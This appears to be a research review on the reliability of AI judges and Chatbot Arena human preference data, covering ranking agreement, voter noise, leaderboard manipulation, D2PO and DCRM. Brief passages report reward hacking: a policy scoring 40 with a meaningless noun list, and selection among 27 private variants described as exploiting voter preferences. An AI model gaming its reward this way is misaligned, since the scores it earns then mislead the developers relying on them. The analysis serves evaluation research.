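Combining AI judges doesn't reliably improve on the best single judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of human preferences in seven languages, ten of twelve judges favored longer responses more often than people did, and a majority vote did no better than the best judge alone. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that training on the average of two judges' scores gave a HealthBench result of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each judge separately. The result rose to 0.347 when they ignored the roughly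 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most. Disagreement between judges is therefore a useful warning, but it can't reveal errors they share.

### Ranking models that are nearly equal

Developers also use judges to rank whole models. AlpacaEval ranks them by their win rate against a fixed *reference model*. Researchers trust such benchmarks largely because their rankings match those from human votes on Chatbot Arena. In *The Progress Illusion*, another paper Goyal co-wrote, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that this check is too easy. It uses models that range from very weak to very strong, but a researcher testing a new training method usually compares slightly different versions of the same model. By the paper's count, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization report only AlpacaEval results.

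They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ the number that they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

and the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means agreement on half the pairs, as chance would give. A tau of 0.87 means that the judge orders about 93% of pairs as people do, and 0.2 means 60%.

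Xu and colleagues then recalculated tau using only pairs of models with similar benchmark scores, a method they took from research on summarization metrics. They set the maximum gap between scores at 2 points for most benchmarks, because published improvements are typically about that size, and at half a point for MT-Bench, which uses a smaller scale.

| Benchmark | Tau, all models | Tau, close pairs |
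|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which adjusts for response length, fell from putting 93% of pairs in the human order to about 60% when the models had similar scores. Some drop is inevitable, since small errors can reverse the order of two nearly equal models, but this one is large enough that a gain of less than 2 points is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. With a margin of 10 points, tau rose back to 0.730, or about 86% of pairs. Even MixEval, which held up best of the five, put only about 69% of close pairs in the human order.

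### The choice of reference model

One possible cause is the reference model. If it is far stronger than the two models being tested, both will lose almost every comparison and score close to zero, even if one is clearly better than the other.

Xu and colleagues first looked for this effect in 55,000 published human votes from Chatbot Arena. They ranked the models using only the votes that involved a given reference model. Tau with the official Arena ranking ranged from 0.58, with Claude Instant as the reference, down to 0.40 with a preview version of GPT-4, which is AlpacaEval's standard reference. In general, the rankings were more accurate for models of roughly the same strength as the reference.

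But changing the reference didn't solve the problem when the judge was an LLM. The researchers reran AlpacaEval with 20 references, grouped by strength. For models less than 2 points apart, average tau was between −0.01 and 0.14 in every group.

WildBench, which averages results against three references of different strengths, appears to do better, though its published scores include only 11 pairs of models under 2 points apart. It put 8 of those pairs in the human order, for a tau of 0.455, and one more mistake would have lowered tau to 0.27. Used separately, the three references gave taus of −0.33, 0 and −0.43 for models that close. Using all three also triples the number of comparisons. When Xu and colleagues mixed references in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, the results for close models didn't consistently improve.

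### How much of the disagreement is the judge's fault?

Human rankings of similar models are noisy too. If two models are almost equally good, their order on Chatbot Arena may depend on which visitors happened to vote, and even a perfect judge would often disagree with it. Suppose that the human ranking puts a fraction $a$ of close pairs in the true order, that the judge does so for a fraction $b$, and that their errors are independent. Then

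$$\tau = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

If the human order is right 90% of the time, a tau of 0.2 means the judge is right only 62.5% of the time. If the human order is right 70% of the time, the judge is right 75% of the time. If the human order is right only 60% of the time, a perfect judge would score 0.2.

Xu and colleagues don't estimate how reliable the human order is for close pairs, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the AI judge and how much from the human voters. Their experiment with Arena votes suggests that the voters' share could be large, since rankings from one part of the human data matched the full ranking with a tau below 0.6. That comparison included models of all strengths, though it used far fewer votes than the official ranking. They also acknowledge that other researchers have questioned how reliable Arena votes are. Small gains on AlpacaEval are still poor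 evidence that a model is better, because a researcher can't tell whether the judge or the voters are wrong.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well people and AI judges rank responses with checkable requirements. It uses sets of responses to 842 instructions, with each set written by a single model. A response counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more. People ranked the responses with a tau of 0.755, compared with 0.609 for the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and 0.525 for GPT-5.1. None of the dedicated reward models exceeded 0.2. People do find close comparisons hard, but the judges make considerably more errors on this kind of task. The judges also did worse as the responses got better.

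Training on a judge's scores depends on comparing responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts tended to get good responses. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random choice.

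This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which left two-thirds of the pairs tied. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. Its accuracy was 94% when the responses differed greatly in quality and 66% when they were close. Landesberg didn't train a policy on these scores, but a policy's responses to a single prompt are often similar, and GPT-5 was least accurate on such comparisons.

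## Flaws in human preference data and attempts to improve it

Researchers usually check AI judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, which had collected about two million by October 2024. They also train and test reward models on the votes the site publishes. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) asked how much bad voting it would take to change the site's rankings.

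They describe three kinds of poor vote. Some visitors come for free access to chatbots and vote carelessly. Others may vote to push a particular model up the ranking. Some votes are arbitrary even though the voter is trying to judge well, because the question is open-ended and neither answer is clearly better.

### Careless votes

To simulate careless voting, Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, and replaced some of the votes with random ones. Among their three test models, replacing 10% of the votes moved Mistral-7B down from 36th to 41st, moved Llama-2-13B up from 39th to 34th, and left Llama-2-7B at 21st.

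Random votes don't favor any model. They pull every win rate toward 50%, which narrows the gaps between models but mostly preserves their order. Ignoring ties, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons would win 59% if a tenth of the votes were random. The changes in rank, with one model rising and another falling, were therefore probably due to chance among models with nearly equal scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, so chance could easily affect their ranks. The live site had over 35 times as many votes in total, so random voting should disturb its ranking less, except for newly added models.

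But careless votes may not be random. A visitor who only glances at two answers may well pick the longer or more neatly formatted one. Collecting more votes wouldn't cancel out errors that all favor the same kind of answer, and a reward model trained on the votes would learn them. Zhao and colleagues didn't simulate such errors.

The 10% figure is an assumption. The researchers found no studies of how carefully typical visitors vote, so the true share of careless votes is unknown. They also assumed that the site filtered out few bad votes. The site limited the number of votes from each internet address and looked for users with unusual voting patterns, but the researchers argue that these filters mostly catch bots.

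### Careful annotators who disagree

An obvious way to find careless voters is to look for people who often disagree with everyone else. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this could work by recruiting four computer science undergraduates who were keen on language research and giving them as much time as they wanted. The students judged four models' answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", rating the thesis, organization, reasoning, perspectives and writing style separately.

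The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A$ is the observed rate of agreement and $A_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues calculated kappa for each of the five qualities on four pairs of models. Of the 20 values, 17 were below 0.12 and five of those were negative. The highest was 0.27, which would mean about 64% agreement if chance produced 50%. Agreement was low even when the students compared GPT-3.5 with the much stronger GPT-4o.

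So a voter who disagrees with the majority may be careless, or may value different qualities in an answer. A filter based on disagreement would remove both kinds of voter. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the model rankings implied by each person's votes, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. That would work only for people who vote many times.

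They also argue against treating arbitrary votes as noise, because an even split between two models' answers is evidence that the models are about equally good at such questions. But when these questions dominate the site, they obscure the ones on which models differ. One remedy would be to give more weight to the questions that best separate the models.

### Manipulation and private testing

Manipulative votes do more damage than random ones because they all favor the same model. In the simulation, manipulating 10% of votes raised each of the three test models by at least four places. Zhao and colleagues also got automated votes past the live site's bot detection. They recorded only ties to avoid favoring any model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with the site's developers, lists the site's defenses as bot protection,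 limits on voting and detection of malicious users, with logins to be added. The developers knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

A company can also gain an advantage without casting any votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons and found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. This practice inflates scores even when the versions are equally good. If 27 such versions have normally distributed measurement errors, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high.

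Access to Arena data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much the data could help, they trained a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automated benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site, as they disclose in the paper.

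The site's operator, now called Arena, disputed several of these findings. It estimated that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage fades as new visitors vote. An 11-point lead over an otherwise equal model corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons. Arena also pointed out that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the training experiment doesn't show how much the data would help with human voters.

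New votes remove the effect of luck, but they don't help if visitors like the wrong things and a company has found the version they like best. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site described Meta's Llama 4 entry as a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Choosing among 27 versions by their votes is a weak form of training on those votes, and it carries the same risk of reward hacking.

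Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), includes neither change. Arena does mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. A company that shows a model on the site shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one shown.

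### Collecting labels as the policy changes

Even carefully made labels go out of date during training, because the policy's responses drift away from the ones people compared. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), which Goyal co-wrote, is an attempt to solve this by spreading a fixed budget of labels over the training run.

D2PO starts with a reward model and a policy trained on the same 1,600 labeled pairs. It then repeats four steps:

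1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model marks the response it scores higher as preferred, and the policy trains on these pairs with DPO.
3. The developer picks a few of the recent pairs, usually those with the smallest gap in score, and gets "gold" labels for them from a trusted source.
4. The reward model trains on the gold labels, and so does the policy.

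The reward model's labels in the second step cost almost nothing, so the policy can train on many of them. In one task, it trained on 16 for every gold label. The reward model never trains on its own labels.

None of the experiments used human labelers. In four artificial tasks, the gold labels came from a formula, so the researchers could measure the true reward exactly. In Word Collector, for example, a response earns a point for each of 30 common words it contains. For ordinary chat, the gold labels came from GPT-4 or from a strong existing reward model.

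Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 pairs and never updated it, and it quickly went out of date. On most tasks its agreement with the gold labels fell as the policy trained, in places to about 50%, which is chance. D2PO's reward model stayed above chance with far fewer labels.

D2PO reduced the number of gold labels needed on some tasks. In Word Collector, it needed about 100 new gold labels to reach a reward that took about 300 when the policy trained on gold labels alone. On a task that involved working through arithmetic, it had no clear advantage. In the chat experiments, D2PO gained more reward than the other methods from 500 gold labels, but its scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval showed no consistent improvement.

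Singhal and colleagues also tried using the policy as its own judge, using the DPO formula to infer its preferences from its probabilities. Training failed to converge on two of the four artificial tasks and went poorly on Word Collector, though this version did best on the fourth task. They suspect that training on its own noisy labels makes the policy a worse judge, so that errors in one round carry into the next. A separate judge trained with DPO on gold labels alone did about as well as the usual reward model, so keeping the judge separate from the policy seems to matter more than the type of judge.

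D2PO updates its reward model to keep it close to the source of the gold labels, whatever that source rewards. In one artificial task, the reward was the number of different nouns in a response. A model asked to create a time-tracking app wrote a list that began "Data Strips Construction Instrumentation Store Video Police" and scored 40. If people supplied the labels, D2PO would keep the reward model up to date with their preferences, including any preference for longer or more polished responses.

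### Choosing pairs with fewer irrelevant differences

The two responses in a preference pair usually differ in many ways, and a model trained with DPO can learn from all of these differences. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on pairs in which the preferred response always came from Gemma-2-9B and the other from the weaker Mistral-7B. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, and after training, LLaMA's did too. LLaMA's raw AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Another trial used human solutions to school mathematics problems as the preferred responses and the model's own solutions as the dispreferred ones. The model's accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and it began to write repetitive, meaningless calculations.

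Their measure, the *distance-calibrated reward margin* (DCRM), favors pairs with a large reward gap and few other differences:

$$\text{DCRM}(y^+, y^-) = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

In the numerator, $r_\Delta$ is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score gap into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula. The denominator adds two distances. The first, $e_\Delta$, is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The second, $p_\Delta$, is the gap between the log-probabilities the model gives the two responses before training.

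For a pair with a reward gap of 0.03, the numerator is about 0.0075. The pair scores 0.000062 if the distances add up to 120, and about a fifth as much, 0.0000125, if they add up to 600.

Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal tried, the correlation between average DCRM and improvement was 0.59 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench. Huang and Goyal attribute the leveling off of improvement at the highest DCRM values to the limits of the reward model.

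Those correlations partly reflect who wrote the responses, because the datasets made from the trained model's own responses had especially high DCRM. Re-pairing is a better test because it keeps the sources the same. The usual method samples five responses to a prompt from one model and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Huang and Goyal instead chose the pair with the highest DCRM. The table gives the win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

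| Model trained | Source of responses | Original pairs | Highest-DCRM pairs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | The model itself | 22.36% | 22.41% | 0.05 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral | 15.49% | 17.42% | 1.93 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 14.13% | 16.82% | 2.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | The model itself | 22.80% | 24.77% | 1.97 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral | 19.43% | 21.73% | 2.30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 20.01% | 24.53% | 4.52 |

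Huang and Goyal note that the comparisons involving both Gemma and Mistral aren't strictly fair, because the original pairs used one response from each model while re-pairing could draw on several. The 4.52-point gain shrinks to 2.81 points, and the 2.69-point gain to 0.62, when the baseline is the pair with the largest reward gap from the same pool. A third trained model, Gemma-2B, also improved in all three comparisons. On Arena-Hard, re-pairing lowered one score from 16.67% to 16.07%.

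Against the fairer baselines, six of the nine AlpacaEval gains are below 2 points. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found that the benchmark ranked only about 60% of model pairs that close in the same order as humans did, so any one of these gains is weak evidence. All nine are positive, which would be unlikely if re-pairing had no effect. But the gains may arise only because the reward model that helped choose the pairs and the judge that scored the results both give higher scores to the same surface features.

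DCRM depends heavily on that reward model. When Huang and Goyal left the reward gap out of the formula and chose the most similar pairs, LLaMA-2-7B's win rate fell from 22.41% to 14.81%. The distance terms give some protection against the length shortcut, because two responses that differ in length by 200 tokens have an edit distance of at least 200.

They give little protection against short cues, such as the opening "I'm not entirely sure", which lowered reward models' accuracy in tests by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues. Two answers that differ only in that phrase are very close, so even a modest reward gap would give the pair a high DCRM. The policy would then learn to drop the hedge even when it had reason to be unsure.

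Huang and Goyal also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 chosen pairs per dataset. Before re-pairing, 38–43% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as correctness or helpfulness. After re-pairing, 39–45% were, so most of the prominent differences still weren't ones the researchers wanted the model to learn.

### Asking people for more than a vote

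D2PO and DCRM make better use of labels that record only which response won. Zhao and colleagues propose asking each voter for more, such as a written reason or separate labels for different qualities or parts of a response. Careless voters might think harder or abstain if they had to give a reason, and the reasons could help the site identify bad votes. But people visit the site to use chatbots for free, and too many questions might drive them away.

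A lighter option is to let voters say how confident they are. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers suggested this, among other fixes, after finding that removing less than 0.3% of the ratings could change the top-ranked model on most platforms.

More detailed labels won't necessarily bring agreement. The four students rated five qualities separately and still agreed little. But such labels can show what people disagree about. If one reader marks an answer as too brief and another marks it as about right, a developer can see that they disagree about length and perhaps let users choose the length.

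Goyal's National Science Foundation project would build such distinctions into reward models. Its "evaluation concepts", such as format, level of detail and creativity, are meant to apply to many prompts, whereas a rubric covers only one. According to the foundation's description, the researchers will also collect training examples of good behavior on each concept. Durrett received a partner award of the same size at UT Austin.

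With a score for each concept, a developer could see that training had improved the level of detail but made the formatting worse, which a single reward might hide. The scores would still need a standard for the right level of detail, and the students' ratings suggest that people will often disagree about that on open-ended questions.
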